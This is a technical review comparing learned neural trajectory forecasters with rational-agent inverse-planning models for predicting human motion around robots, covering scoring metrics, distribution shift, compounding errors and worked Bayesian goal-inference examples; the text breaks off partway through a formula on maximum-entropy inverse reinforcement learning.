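# Learned trajectory forecasters versus structured rational-agent models of human behavior

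## What a robot needs from a prediction of human behavior, and how predictions are scored

In robotics, predicting human behavior means estimating what a person will do next from their recent actions and surroundings. Driverless cars, service robots and factory arms need these predictions to plan around where nearby people will be in a few seconds. Researchers build such predictors in two main ways. A learned forecaster is a neural network trained on recorded behavior to output likely future movements, without explicit goals or a planner. A rational-agent model assumes that a person chooses actions to reach a goal efficiently. It infers the likely goal from the movement so far and uses a planner to predict the rest.

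A person and a robot arm might share a workbench, with a cup on the left and a tool 60 centimeters to the right of it. The person starts to reach forward. If they are reaching for the cup, the arm can keep working on the right-hand side. If they are reaching for the tool, the arm has to clear that side or perhaps push the tool closer. The two reaches look much alike for the first few tenths of a second, and by the time they clearly differ, the arm may be too late to do either. *LESS is More* (2020), a paper on models of human choice for robots, distinguishes two needs that both arise here. The robot has to infer the person's intent in order to help, and it has to anticipate the person's movement in order to coordinate with it.

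### The prediction problem

A trajectory is a sequence of positions over time, or of body poses or actions. The predictor receives the past trajectory and a description of the scene, and returns a probability distribution over future trajectories:

p(future trajectory | past trajectory, scene)

Wang, Lavoie and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy*, use essentially this formulation, with one time window for the observations and another for the forecast. The output is a distribution because the same initial motion can continue in several ways. At the bench, it might assign a probability of 0.7 to reaches that end at the cup, 0.25 to reaches that end at the tool, and 0.05 to everything else, such as a hand that stops halfway.

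How far ahead a robot must predict depends on what it uses the prediction for. *Human Motion Trajectory Prediction* (Rudenko, Palmieri and colleagues, 2019), the standard survey of the field, calls one to two seconds short-term and anything up to about 20 seconds long-term. A robot needs a confident short-term prediction to avoid a collision, and several long-term hypotheses to plan a task around someone. Over the longer span, the person's intentions and the map matter far more than the current velocity of a hand or foot. Before any model is chosen, the survey already assumes some notion of rationality, in that people move toward goals and not erratically, because otherwise the problem would be much harder or would have no well-defined answer.

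### Where the two families come from

Rational-agent prediction owes much to cognitive psychology. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) proposed that people infer one another's goals by working out which goal would make the observed actions sensible. Sixteen participants watched short animations of a dot moving through a grid toward one of three marked goals, past a wall that sometimes had a gap in it. When the animation paused, they rated how likely each goal was. The model gave each step a small penalty, made actions with lower penalties more probable, and computed the probability of each goal with Bayes' rule. Its estimates closely matched the participants', including when the dot walked around a wall that had a gap. People then lowered their estimate for the goal straight through the gap, since a dot headed there would have taken the shortcut. The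 version of the model that fit best allowed the goal to change along the way. The study is evidence about how people judge moving dots, but it did not test how people themselves move.

A planner is useful for prediction because it can produce a new path when the surroundings change. An earlier paper by Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe, *Bayesian models of human action understanding*, had already used the idea to predict an agent's actions in novel situations. In *Planning-based Prediction for Pedestrians*, Ziebart, Ratliff and colleagues (2009) brought a related method to robots. They estimated from recorded walks how strongly people avoid different features of the environment, then used a planner to compute probable routes to each destination. They argued that the predictor also works after physical changes to a room, and in entirely different rooms, because the estimates are tied to features rather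 than places.

Learned forecasting of pedestrians took its modern form in *Social LSTM* (Alahi, Goel and colleagues, 2016). Earlier pedestrian models used hand-written rules for how walkers attract and repel one another. *Social LSTM* replaced these rules with a recurrent neural network for each walker, which processes a sequence step by step and shares information with the networks of nearby walkers. The model took 3.2 seconds of everyone's positions as input and predicted the next 4.8 seconds. On five sets of filmed pedestrians, its predicted paths were on average 0.27 meters from the true ones, compared with 0.53 meters for simple extrapolation and 0.39 meters for a hand-written "social force" model.

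The errors at the last predicted moment are less one-sided. The network averaged 0.61 meters, and the social force model, which included predicted destinations, averaged 0.60. On one set, a statistical model that received information about each walker's final destination was off by 0.43 meters, compared with 1.07 for the network. On another set, the same model was off by 1.82 meters, compared with 0.77 for the network. Knowing where someone is going can improve a forecast more than using a better network, but the rest of the model still has to be accurate.

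Rudenko and colleagues divide the field into three families. Physics-based methods extrapolate the current motion with explicit equations, pattern-based methods learn typical motion from data, and planning-based methods reason about goals and compute ways to reach them. Learned forecasters are the modern pattern-based methods, and rational-agent models are the planning-based ones. Physics-based methods need no training set and run fast, so they are still used for collision avoidance over a second or two. At the bench, such a method would project the hand along its present course but could not predict whether it is about to curve toward the tool.

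### Scoring a prediction

The commonest scores measure distance. Average displacement error (ADE) is the mean distance between predicted and actual positions over all T time steps, and final displacement error (FDE) is the distance at the last step alone:

ADE = (1/T) Σₜ ‖ŷₜ − yₜ‖  FDE = ‖ŷ_T − y_T‖

where ŷₜ is the predicted position at step t and yₜ the actual one.

Suppose the hand starts midway between the cup and the tool, and we score the forecast at three moments during the reach. A reach for the cup puts the hand 10, 20 and then 30 centimeters left of the midline at those moments, and a reach for the tool puts it equally far to the right. If the forecast predicts a reach for the tool but the person takes the cup, the errors are 20, 40 and 60 centimeters, so the ADE is 40 centimeters and the FDE is 60 centimeters.

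Now suppose the person takes each object equally often, with no early clue. A forecaster that always predicts the cup reach is off by 0 or by 40, so 20 on average. One that always predicts the hand moving up the midline, where there is nothing to pick up, is off by 20 every time. One that gives each reach a probability of one half, which is the correct answer, also averages 20, so all three have the same ADE. In less symmetrical cases the correct forecast can score worse than a wrong one, because, as Rudenko and colleagues point out, averaging ADE over a predicted distribution favors single-point predictions over distributions that reflect the real uncertainty.

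The usual remedy lets the model submit K trajectories and counts only the best. *Towards Metric-Agnostic Trajectory Forecasting* (2026) writes this minimum ADE, or minADE, as

minADE = minₖ (1/T) Σₜ ‖ŷₜ⁽ᵏ⁾ − yₜ‖, with k running from 1 to K.

With K = 2, a forecaster that submits one cup reach and one tool reach scores a perfect 0, while the other two stay at 20. The metric's users want this result. *FlowATC* (2026), a paper on aircraft, uses the metric because the same flight track may continue into a left turn, a right turn or a holding pattern, and a single-path score would penalize a model for allowing for all of them.

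But counting only the best guess also means that the other guesses don't affect the score. Suppose a person's movement so far points clearly to the cup, the person does take the cup, and two forecasters each submit five guesses. The focused forecaster submits four paths to the cup, each 3 centimeters to the side of the true path, and one path to the tool. The fanned forecaster always submits the same five paths, whatever the person does. They end 30 and 15 centimeters left of the midline, on the midline, and 15 and 30 centimeters right of it.

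| Score | Focused | Fanned |
|---|---|---|
| minADE, K = 5 | 3 cm | 0 cm |
| ADE averaged over the five guesses | 10.4 cm | 20 cm |
| Share of guesses that end at the cup | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Negative log-likelihood of "cup" | 0.22 | 1.61 |

The fan scores better on minADE, but it is useless to the robot because it gives no reason to prefer one side of the bench over the other. *Scene Compliant Trajectory Forecast with Agent-Centric Spatio-Temporal Grids* (2019) notes that best-of-K scoring measures recall (whether any guess was good) but not precision (how many guesses were good). The paper therefore also counts how many predicted points landed on obstacles. Reporting several values of K, as *FlowATC* does with 1, 5 and 20, also helps because it shows how much of a good score comes from extra guesses.

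The last row of the table uses a different kind of measure, log-likelihood, which is the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what actually happened, averaged over the test cases. Papers usually report its negative, so lower is better. In the table, each guess is given one fifth of the probability. A forecaster cannot improve this score by spreading its guesses over every option, because any probability it gives to the tool is no longer available for the cup. However, the measure requires a model that outputs probabilities, not just a few paths, and a single event to which the model gave almost no probability can ruin the average. Rudenko and colleagues still prefer probabilistic measures, even for short horizons.

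*Pedestrian motion prediction evaluation for urban autonomous driving* (2024) notes that most new methods still report ADE, FDE or their minimum versions, although several groups have questioned best-of-K scoring. Papers also do not all compute these metrics the same way. Alahi and colleagues describe their average displacement error as a mean squared error, whereas the 2019 survey quotes results on the same scenes in plain meters. Schumann, Mészáros and colleagues (2025), in *STEP*, a software platform for comparing predictors under equal conditions, warn that papers even differ in which parts of a dataset they include, and that slight differences like these can change the results considerably. Small gaps between scores from different papers are therefore weak evidence that one predictor is better than another.

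### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

All the scores so far come from open-loop tests, in which an evaluator compares the model's output with a recording and the output can't affect what happens next. In a closed-loop test, the output drives a machine, usually in a simulator, and the evaluator counts collisions or completed routes. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025), a survey, distinguishes the two kinds of test this way. At the bench, a closed-loop test would let the arm move based on its predictions, and the person might then hesitate, reach around the arm or give up on the tool.

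A good open-loop score is weak evidence of good closed-loop behavior. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) builds on earlier findings that ADE and FDE do not reliably track closed-loop driving scores. It finds that newer open-loop scores that take safety into account do better, with a rank correlation of 0.90 with closed-loop scores, although only eight methods had complete results on both of the benchmarks it compared. These methods choose a car's own path and do not predict other people, so the result is little direct evidence about the bench. The paper suggests that the remaining gap arises because small deviations compound into failures, and this explanation applies more easily to the bench. For example, if the arm wrongly predicts that the person will reach for the cup, it moves to the right, the person pauses, and the pause resembles nothing in the recordings.

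*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that closed-loop results also depend on the controller, the simulator and chance, and recommends at least one open-loop and one closed-loop test. For robots that work with people, the simulated person is also a model of human behavior and may share the predictor's mistakes. Some evaluations try to make these tests more informative. *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026) reports collisions and distance errors at every half-second up to six seconds, which shows when a system begins to drift. The 2024 pedestrian paper recomputes ADE each time a new observation arrives, and this version correlates better with driving performance.

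### Distribution shift

A predictor can do well on all of these tests and still fail at another workbench because of distribution shift, a difference between the situations or people in the training data and those the robot meets in use. The inputs may be new while people respond to them as before, as when a cup is behind a box and the person reaches around it. Or the inputs may look familiar while the response differs, as when a left-handed colleague takes over and the same first movement leads to a different place.

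At the workbench, the layout, the task and the person can all be new. The layout changes when someone moves the cup. In an example from Rudenko and colleagues, the furniture in an office has moved, and the patterns a robot's model learned around the old obstacles don't account for the new ones. The task changes when the person stops assembling and starts packing, so the tool is no longer the natural next thing to pick up. The person can change in handedness, speed or habit. Wang and colleagues list examples of all three, including unfamiliar home and factory layouts, revised task specifications and agents not seen before, and add shifting driving norms for cars.

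The robot's own behavior is a less obvious source of novelty. If the recordings show people working beside a motionless arm, they contain no examples of people making way for a moving one. The arm also acts on its predictions, so replacing the predictor changes how the arm moves and therefore how people around it behave. The remaining source is sensor noise. Benchmarks usually supply clean positions, but a camera above the bench loses track of the hand whenever the arm blocks its view.

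Few evaluations cover this range. In the usual pedestrian test, which Alahi and colleagues also used, a model trains on four sets of recordings and is tested on the fifth. The location and the crowd change, but the recordings still show people walking across an outdoor space, filmed by a fixed camera. The 2019 survey reported that surprisingly few authors tested robustness to faulty sensing or changed maps. In 2025, Schumann and colleagues found that state-of-the-art predictors were still vulnerable to distribution shift.

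Rudenko and colleagues judged that planning-based predictors generalize to new environments better than pattern-based ones, provided that someone can specify the goals and supply a map. They also conceded that too few studies had compared the approaches directly. The field has meanwhile put most of its effort into learning. In *Recent Advances in Multi-Agent Human Trajectory Prediction*, Finet, Da Silva Martins and colleagues (2025) call the move from physics-based to data-driven pedestrian models nearly complete, and review only data-driven models.

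This leaves three open questions for someone choosing a predictor for the bench. The first is which kind stays accurate when the cup moves, the job changes or a different person sits down. The second is whether an engineer can find the cause of a wrong prediction, such as a missing goal or a badly set cost function, and correct it without retraining the whole model. The third is whether a hybrid, which combines learned components with explicit goals or an explicit planner, can both generalize and remain repairable, or whether it gives up some of each.

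## Building a learned trajectory forecaster

A learned forecaster predicts movement from patterns in recorded trajectories, without an explicit model of why people move as they do. Its designers choose the network's inputs, the form of its output and the error it minimizes. A Stanford AI Lab introduction to the field calls such methods "phenomenological", as opposed to "ontological" methods, which assume some structure in how people decide. With fewer assumptions, a model can fit behavior that its designers did not anticipate, but it needs far more data.

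### From recordings to training examples

Engineers start with recordings from which software has already extracted everyone's positions. They cut the recordings into windows. The first part of each window is the input and the rest is the correct answer, so nobody has to label the examples by hand.

The driverless-car company Waymo has done this on a very large scale. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) used 447,000 hours of driving, divided into 59.8 million 30-second segments. Each training example pairs five seconds of history with the following eleven seconds. A new example starts every 1.5 seconds, so each segment yields about nine, for a total of 541 million. Because neighboring examples overlap heavily, this total overstates how much distinct behavior the data contain. The team also left out every mile that the car drove itself,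 so the other road users in the data are responding to a human driver, not to the machine that will use the forecasts.

### Encoding the scene

The network's input must represent an agent's history, its surroundings and the other agents as numbers. Waymo's model receives each agent's position, heading, velocity and size at every past time step, the road as a set of short line segments, and the state of each traffic light. A transformer, a network that learns how to relate each element of its input to every other, combines these inputs into a list of vectors that summarize the scene.

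Pedestrian forecasters often start from a camera image instead. As Finet and colleagues describe, a separate network assigns each pixel to a class such as wall, door or bench, and the forecaster receives the resulting map. They add that leaving out the surroundings limits how well a forecaster generalizes to other scenes. At the workbench, the input would include the positions of the cup, the tool and the arm's joints. Anything missing from the input can't affect the forecast, so a network that receives the cup's position but not its contents can't learn that people ignore an empty cup.

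### Choosing an output distribution

If engineers train a network to output one path and minimize squared distance, its prediction will drift toward the average of the possible futures. At the bench, that average is the hand moving up the midline. The main output designs avoid that average in different ways.

A latent-variable model adds a hidden variable z, which stands for the kind of future that is about to happen. With x for the past and the scene, and y for the future path, the forecast is

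p(y | x) = Σ_z p(y | x, z) p(z | x)

At the bench, one value of z might stand for cup reaches and another for tool reaches, each with its own probability and spread of paths. The network learns these values without labels, so they may not match anything a person would name. The usual model of this kind is the conditional variational autoencoder. The main alternative, the generative adversarial network, turns random numbers directly into plausible paths. The Stanford introduction favors the autoencoder partly because it gives the distribution as a formula, whereas the adversarial network gives only samples, from which users have to estimate even the mean. *Trajectron++* (2020), a well-known latent-variable forecaster, added maps and limits on how each kind of agent can physically move, and it can also take the robot's plan as an input.

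Anchor-based models fix a set of typical paths or endpoints in advance. The network then gives each anchor a probability and a small correction. This guarantees some variety, needs only one pass through the network, and gives a planner a short list of candidates. But someone has to choose the anchors, and anchors taken from the old bench layout will be in the wrong places after the cup moves. Many newer models replace anchors with queries, vectors learned in training that each produce one candidate path. Goal-conditioned networks predict a destination before the path.

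Autoregressive models predict the future one small movement at a time, basing each movement on those before it. They do not need anchors or a hidden variable, because sampling produces a variety of futures. They also let agents react to one another during the forecast. However, they are slower, because each step can be computed only after the previous one.

Diffusion models start from a noisy trajectory, and a network removes the noise over several passes until a plausible path remains. The closely related flow models learn a velocity that carries random points to realistic paths. Both produce smooth, continuous trajectories of almost any shape, and engineers can steer the samples away from obstacles during generation. However, both need several passes per sample, and computing the probability of a given path, which the log-likelihood score requires, takes a lot of computation.

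### Motion tokens in full

*MotionLM* (Seff, Cera and colleagues, 2023) predicts each road user's next movement from the movements so far, much as a language model predicts the next word fragment, or token, from the text so far. Waymo's 2025 report uses the same design for eight agents at once.

The first task is to turn continuous paths into tokens. Each token describes the displacement along two axes over half a second. Each axis has 13 options, so there are 13 × 13 = 169 tokens. The middle option means "the same displacement as last time", and the others add to it or subtract from it. Suppose we rebuilt this vocabulary for the bench with options 2 centimeters apart, and the hand had just moved 10 centimeters to the left. The middle option would move it another 10 centimeters left, and the neighboring ones 8 or 12. A small vocabulary is enough because speeds usually change smoothly.

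Let S be the encoded scene, aₜᵐ the token of agent m at step t, and Aₜ the tokens of all M agents at that step. A_<t stands for all tokens before step t. The model splits the probability of a joint future into steps, and then splits each step into agents:

p(A₁, …, A_T | S) = ∏ₜ p(Aₜ | A_<t, S)

p(Aₜ | A_<t, S) = ∏ₘ p(aₜᵐ | A_<t, S)

The first equation is always true, because any joint probability factors this way. The second assumes that the agents are independent within a step, given their shared past.

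Training minimizes the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that actually occurred:

L = − Σₜ Σₘ log p(aₜᵐ | A_<t, S)

The loss on a token is 0.69 if the model gives the true token a probability of 0.5, and 5.13 if it guesses evenly among all 169 tokens. The sum of these losses over an example is the negative log-likelihood of the recorded future in token form. During training, the model receives the true earlier tokens instead of its own predictions. This technique, called teacher forcing, lets the computer process all the steps in parallel.

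To make a forecast, the model samples a token for every agent, adds these tokens to the history, and repeats. An 11-second forecast takes 22 steps, so forecasting eight agents takes 176 tokens. Each run, called a rollout, is one possible future. Baniodeh and colleagues draw 64 rollouts and cluster them into 12 representative paths per agent, each with a probability. Using more rollouts estimates the distribution more accurately but takes more computation. Seff and colleagues used 512 for each copy of the model in their best results, although 32 were enough to beat the previous leader on their main joint-prediction score.

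The independence assumption leaves out coordination within a single half-second step. Suppose two people at the bench both want the cup, and in the recordings exactly one of them reaches first, each equally often. The best the model can do is give each person a one-half probability of reaching. It then predicts that both reach at once a quarter of the time and that neither does another quarter of the time, although these outcomes never occur in the recordings. At the next step, each person's forecast takes the other's movement into account, so one of them can pull back, but the simultaneous reach stays in the rollout.

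Seff and colleagues defend the assumption by pointing out that drivers generally need at least half a second to lift off the accelerator after the car ahead brakes. Letting the agents react between steps does matter. When they removed all exchange between the agents' forecasts, the rate of overlapping predicted paths (in effect, predicted collisions) rose from 2.9 to 4.0 percent. Two people passing a tool from hand to hand probably adjust to each other faster than drivers do, so a bench version would need more and shorter steps.

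### Forecasting body poses for close collaboration

A car's forecaster can treat a pedestrian as a moving point, but a forecaster for a robot arm that shares a bench with someone has to predict where the person's elbow will be as well as their hand. Its output is therefore a sequence of poses, each a list of joint positions in three dimensions, and its horizon is shorter, at about a second.

*Adaptive Interaction Network for Human Motion Prediction During Human-Robot Collaboration* (Liu, Lin and Cui, 2026) describes a recent learned forecaster. One branch of the network encodes the person's past poses, a second encodes the robot's, and attention layers connect the two. The network first predicts a coarse overall movement and then refines the individual joints. Earlier methods often used the path of the hips as the coarse movement. This works for someone walking, but a person at a bench moves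 mostly their arms, so this network learns its own summary from all the joints.

On recordings of people working with a robot arm in a kitchen, the mean error per joint was 5.5 millimeters after a tenth of a second and 46.7 millimeters after one second. On recordings of people near a four-legged robot, the error after one second was 100 millimeters. These averages probably understate the error in forecasting a reach, because they include joints that hardly move. The network also outputs only one future, so if a reach could end at the cup or the tool, it cannot assign a probability to each. According to the paper, abrupt events such as collisions are also hard for predictors of this kind.

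Evidence is mixed on whether giving a forecaster the robot's motion as input improves its predictions. Liu and colleagues tested seven earlier networks on the kitchen data with and without this input, and five did worse on average with it. Their own design's error fell only from 27.9 to 27.3 millimeters. Either the networks don't yet use the robot's motion well, or that motion does little to help predict the person's next second of movement in these recordings.

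Small datasets make it hard to tell which. The three datasets in the study last between 41 minutes and 1.9 hours, and Waymo's driving data are more than 200,000 times as long as the longest of them. *InteRACT* (2023), which extended the kitchen dataset, notes that an earlier collection of two-person motion contained only six minutes. Its own human-robot data consist of 217 episodes in which an operator controlled the arm remotely. Data were still scarce in 2026, when Sun, Fu and colleagues recorded a new set of people handing objects to robots and used a video diffusion model to synthesize more for *RGB-D Video Generation for Improving Human-to-Robot Object Handover Prediction*.

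*UPTor* (Nilavadi, Rudenko and Linder, 2025) forecasts pose for robots that move among people, rather than for the workbench. It predicts a person's full pose together with their path through the room. Its compact transformer outputs the whole sequence at once to run in real time.

### Errors that compound

A token model receives true histories during training but its own output in use. One slightly wrong token can put the predicted hand where no recorded hand was at that moment, which makes the next token less reliable, and the error grows. Models that output the whole path at once avoid this feedback loop within a forecast. Every design still faces a second loop, because the robot's response to a wrong forecast changes what the person does next.

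The standard analysis comes from behavior cloning, which means training a policy (a rule giving the probability of each action in each state) by supervised learning to copy recorded actions. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the classic bound. Suppose the policy π picks a wrong action with probability ε in the states that the expert visits. Over T steps, each costing between 0 and 1, its expected total cost J then satisfies

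J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

where π* is the expert's policy. If mistakes had no consequences for later steps, the extra cost would be at most Tε.

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) explains why the loss can grow with the square of the horizon. If the policy errs with probability ε at each step, the probability that its first mistake comes at step t is ε(1 − ε)ᵗ⁻¹. If it never recovers, it loses that step and all the later ones, T − t + 1 in total. For the 22 steps of a Waymo forecast and an illustrative error rate of 1 percent, the expected loss is about 2.4 steps, compared with 0.22 if each mistake affected only its own step. Doubling the horizon to 44 steps raises the expected loss to about 8.6, almost four times as much.

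This is a worst case, in which mistakes are never corrected. A hand that drifts 2 centimeters off course can usually still reach the cup. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, proved that total error grows at most linearly with the horizon if training minimizes the logarithmic loss, as *MotionLM* does, and a single policy serves all time steps. But that result requires an expert who always does the same thing in the same state, and a model class that can represent the expert exactly. If the expert's behavior varies, as people's does, the quadratic growth can remain unless mistakes are recoverable. Seff and colleagues accept that errors can compound in their model in principle, but report that it still forecasts well in practice. They suspect that coarse tokens help by hiding small inaccuracies.

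The distant future is harder to predict, so an error curve that rises with the horizon does not prove that errors are compounding. A better check is to compare the model's accuracy at a late step when it receives the true history up to that point with its accuracy at the same step when it runs on its own output. Impossible movements late in a rollout, such as a hand passing through a box, are another sign of compounding. A good open-loop score followed by failure in closed-loop tests is a sign that errors are compounding through the loop with the robot.

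Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger. It runs the learned policy, records what the expert would have done in the states the policy reached, adds these answers to the data and trains again. This suits a robot with a human teacher better than a forecaster, because researchers can't put a passer-by into a situation that exists only in a model's rollout and ask for their next step. The nearest equivalent for the bench is to record people again while the arm runs on the current forecaster, and repeat this whenever the forecaster changes.

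### Shortcuts

A forecaster can also predict well for the wrong reason. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a network that learns to drive from images showing a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network can match the recordings almost perfectly by braking when the light is on, without learning to brake for pedestrians. When it drives the car itself, it never starts to brake, because the light comes on only after braking has begun.

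Their evidence that this happens in practice includes results from an earlier study of simulated driving, in which one network received the car's own past path and an otherwise identical network did not.

| | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on held-out recordings (lower is better) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.9 | 269.0 |
| Interventions | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| Collisions | 6.5 | 3.4 |

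The network with more information predicted the recordings better but drove worse. The collision counts varied widely, but the other measures support the same conclusion. The network probably learned mostly to continue the driver's recent actions, since these are an excellent predictor of what the driver is doing now. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) calls the result latching, where a car that begins to brake keeps braking. However, the paper argues that the problem comes less from misidentifying what causes the driver's actions than from the shift between the states in the recordings and those the policy itself produces, and that this shift should be measured and corrected directly. Under either explanation, a test on held-out recordings won't reveal the problem, because continuing the driver's recent actions also predicts those recordings well.

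The brake light problem could easily arise at the workbench too. Suppose a human operator controlled the arm during recording and pulled it back whenever the person seemed about to reach for the tool. In the data, the arm's retreat then reliably comes just before the reach, and a forecaster that receives the arm's position can learn to predict the reach from the retreat. Once that forecaster controls the arm, the arm stays in place, because it retreats only after a reach is forecast and the forecaster needs the retreat to make that forecast.

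*MotionLM* includes a measured example of the same confusion. Engineers often want to know how others would respond if the robot followed a certain plan, and Seff and colleagues compared two ways to forecast this. In one, the forecast for the other agent at each step depended only on what the first agent had done so far. In the other, it could draw on the first agent's entire future. The second had a lower minADE, 0.590 meters compared with 0.600, but many of its forecasts made no sense as reactions. If a driverless car is waiting behind another car, such a model can treat driving forward as safe, because in the recordings the car behind moves when the car in front does. In reality, the driverless car would hit the one in front.

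Shortcuts can also come from the most common patterns in the data. *CausalVAD* (2026) points out that in nuScenes, a widely used driving dataset, cars on straight lanes nearly always go straight. A network trained on this dataset can therefore overlook the sideways motion of a car cutting in.

Researchers look for such shortcuts by changing an input that should make no difference. *CausalAgents* (2022) removed road users that human labelers had judged irrelevant to the driverless car. The minADE usually changed by at most 0.1 meters, but in a long tail of cases it changed by more than a meter, sometimes by as much as 8 meters.

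Jost, Paparusso and colleagues (2026) found in *Super Agents and Confounders* that newer forecasters still have this weakness. They measured how much each surrounding road user improved or worsened a forecast. For one network on nuScenes, the minADE over ten predictions was 1.12 meters with no other road users in the input, 1.05 with all of them, and 0.96 with only the helpful ones. The last figure is somewhat optimistic because the researchers picked the helpful ones after seeing the true outcome. On the larger Waymo dataset, including the other road users cut the error by about a fifth for all three networks tested. The harmful ones barely increased the error for two of these networks, but increased it by about 8 percent for the third, which forecasts two interacting road users jointly.

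Jost and colleagues also trained the nuScenes network five times on the same data, changing only the random starting point. The five versions agreed on which road users were helpful only slightly more than chance would predict. If the networks had learned who influences whom, they should have largely agreed. Jost and colleagues then added a component that compresses the information about other road users. It made the forecasts less sensitive to noise and to the removal of irrelevant road users, but the networks became no better at telling relevant road users from irrelevant ones.

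*CausalAgents* found that larger datasets and data augmentation (here, training on altered copies of the scenes) also reduce the sensitivity. It still concluded that learned forecasters may not be reliable enough on their own, and that engineers need to think carefully about how to combine them with non-learned components.

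## Building a rational-agent predictor

To build a rational-agent model, engineers specify what a person might want, what the person tries to avoid, and which movements are possible. They usually use recordings to set only a handful of weights, and a simple version needs no recordings.

### States, actions and goals

A rational-agent predictor starts with a Markov decision process, a standard way to describe a task. It lists the possible states of the world, the actions available in each state, the state each action leads to, and the penalty or reward for taking it. In the mazes that Baker and colleagues used, the state held the positions of the dot, the walls and the goals, and the dot could stay put or move in eight directions. Staying put carried the same penalty as a straight step, so waiting on the way to a goal only added to the dot's total penalty.

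We can divide the workbench surface into squares 6 centimeters wide. The hand starts on the midline, with the cup (goal A) five squares to the left and the tool (goal B) five squares to the right. At each step the hand moves one square left, right or forward. To keep the arithmetic short, we count only sideways distance, so a step forward brings the hand no closer to either object.

### From features to costs

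A reward function gives each action in each state a score that stands for what the person wants and avoids. Builders usually write it as a weighted sum of features:

r(s, a) = θ₁φ₁(s, a) + θ₂φ₂(s, a) + … + θₖφₖ(s, a)

Each feature φ measures something about the action, and its weight θ is how much that matters to the person. *On complementing end-to-end human behavior predictors with planning* (Sun, Jia and Dragan, 2021) gives a typical list for drivers. A path's reward falls when the car departs from the speed limit, keeps an unusual gap to the car in front, accelerates hard or jerkily, comes close to other cars, or stays far from its next short-term goal. At the bench, the features might be the length of the reach, how close the hand comes to the robot arm, and how far the person has to lean. The worked example uses only the length of the reach, and each step has a reward of −1.

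For each goal g, the planner now computes the total cost of reaching g if the person takes action a in state s and follows the cheapest route from then on:

Q_g(s, a) = c(s, a) + C_g(s′)

C_g(s) = minₐ Q_g(s, a)

Here c is the cost of the action, s′ is the state it leads to, and C_g is the lowest cost of getting from a state to the goal. C_g is zero at the goal, and the planner works backward from there. From the midline, a step in either direction has a cost of 1. Stepping left leaves the cup 4 steps away, for a total of 5, and stepping right leaves it 6 steps away, for a total of 7.

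### From costs to probabilities

If the model assumed that people always take the cheapest route, a single wasted movement would rule out a goal for good. The Boltzmann rule avoids this by making cheaper actions exponentially more likely, while leaving every action possible:

π(a | s, g) = exp(−β Q_g(s, a)) / Σₐ′ exp(−β Q_g(s, a′))

The assumption behind the rule, Boltzmann rationality, is that people are noisy but not systematically wrong. The rationality coefficient β sets the amount of noise. At zero, all actions are equally likely, and at high values the person almost always takes the cheapest one. With β = 1, the first step at the bench looks like this:

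| First step | Total cost to the cup | Total cost to the tool | Probability if the goal is the cup | Probability if the goal is the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 5 | 7 | 0.67 | 0.09 |
| Forward | 6 | 6 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Right | 7 | 5 | 0.09 | 0.67 |

Someone who wants the cup moves toward it only two times in three, so their reach is very unsteady. At β = 3, they would move toward it 95 percent of the time.

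### Inferring the goal

Inverse planning runs this calculation backward with Bayes' rule. The probability of a goal is proportional to its prior probability, multiplied by the probability that someone with that goal would have made each of the observed movements:

P(g | a₁, …, aₜ) ∝ P(g) ∏_τ π(a_τ | s_τ, g)

Suppose the cup and the tool start at 0.5 each and the hand moves one step left. The probability of the cup becomes

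0.5 × 0.665 / (0.5 × 0.665 + 0.5 × 0.090) = 0.88

A second step left raises the probability to 0.98. With β at 0.2, the same two steps give only 0.60 and 0.69, because someone who acts that randomly often moves the wrong way. A step forward is equally likely under both goals, so it doesn't change the probability.

Each step left multiplies the odds that the cup is the goal by e^(2β). The exponent includes a factor of 2 because a step in the wrong direction adds two steps to the path, the step itself and another to undo it. A larger β therefore makes the estimate settle faster. At β = 5, one step left would give the cup a probability of 99.995 percent, even if the hand had only drifted.

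The result also depends on the prior. If the person uses the tool all day and rarely drinks, the cup might start with a probability of 0.1. One step left then raises it to 0.45, and two steps raise it to 0.86.

### Predicting from the updated goals

To predict the next movement, the model averages over the goals, weighting each by its current probability:

P(a | a₁, …, aₜ) = Σ_g π(a | s, g) P(g | a₁, …, aₜ)

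After one step left, the next step is left with probability 0.60, forward with 0.24 and right with 0.16. To look further ahead, the computer starts from the hand's present square and spreads the probability over neighboring squares according to the policy for one goal. It repeats this for each future step and each goal, then combines the results into a probability for every square at every moment. The robot can plan around these probabilities. In the pedestrian work of Ziebart and colleagues, for example, a robot balanced its own travel time against the disruption it caused to walkers.

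Now suppose someone puts a box on the bench, directly in front of the hand and to its left. Pushing against the box uses a step without moving the hand. The shortest route to the cup is now one step right, two forward past the box, then six left, for a total of nine. The builder updates the map and reruns the planner. Before the person has moved, the predicted probability that the first step goes right rises from 0.38 to 0.58, even though nobody has recorded a reach around a box.

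The box also changes how a movement affects the goal probabilities. On the open bench, a step right would lower the probability that the goal is the cup to 0.12. With the box there, a step right is the best first move toward either object and equally likely under both goals, so the probability stays at 0.5. It then rises to 0.76 if the hand next moves forward, or falls to 0.14 if the hand moves right again.

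Participants in Baker and colleagues' study judged moving dots in much the same way. When the shortest routes to two goals shared a path around a wall, they rated the goals about equally likely until the dot passed the wall and turned toward one. Starting with equal odds is a simplification, however, because a person may put off getting a cup nine steps away.

### Learning the weights from recordings

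In the example, the builder set the only weight by hand. This gets difficult with several features. Few people could say how many extra centimeters they would reach to stay clear of a moving arm. Inverse reinforcement learning instead estimates the weights from recorded behavior. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) introduced the best-known method.

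The method applies the Boltzmann rule to whole paths. Let f_ζ be the feature counts of a path ζ, meaning each feature summed over all its steps. Then

P(ζ | θ) = exp(θ·f_ζ) / Z(θ)

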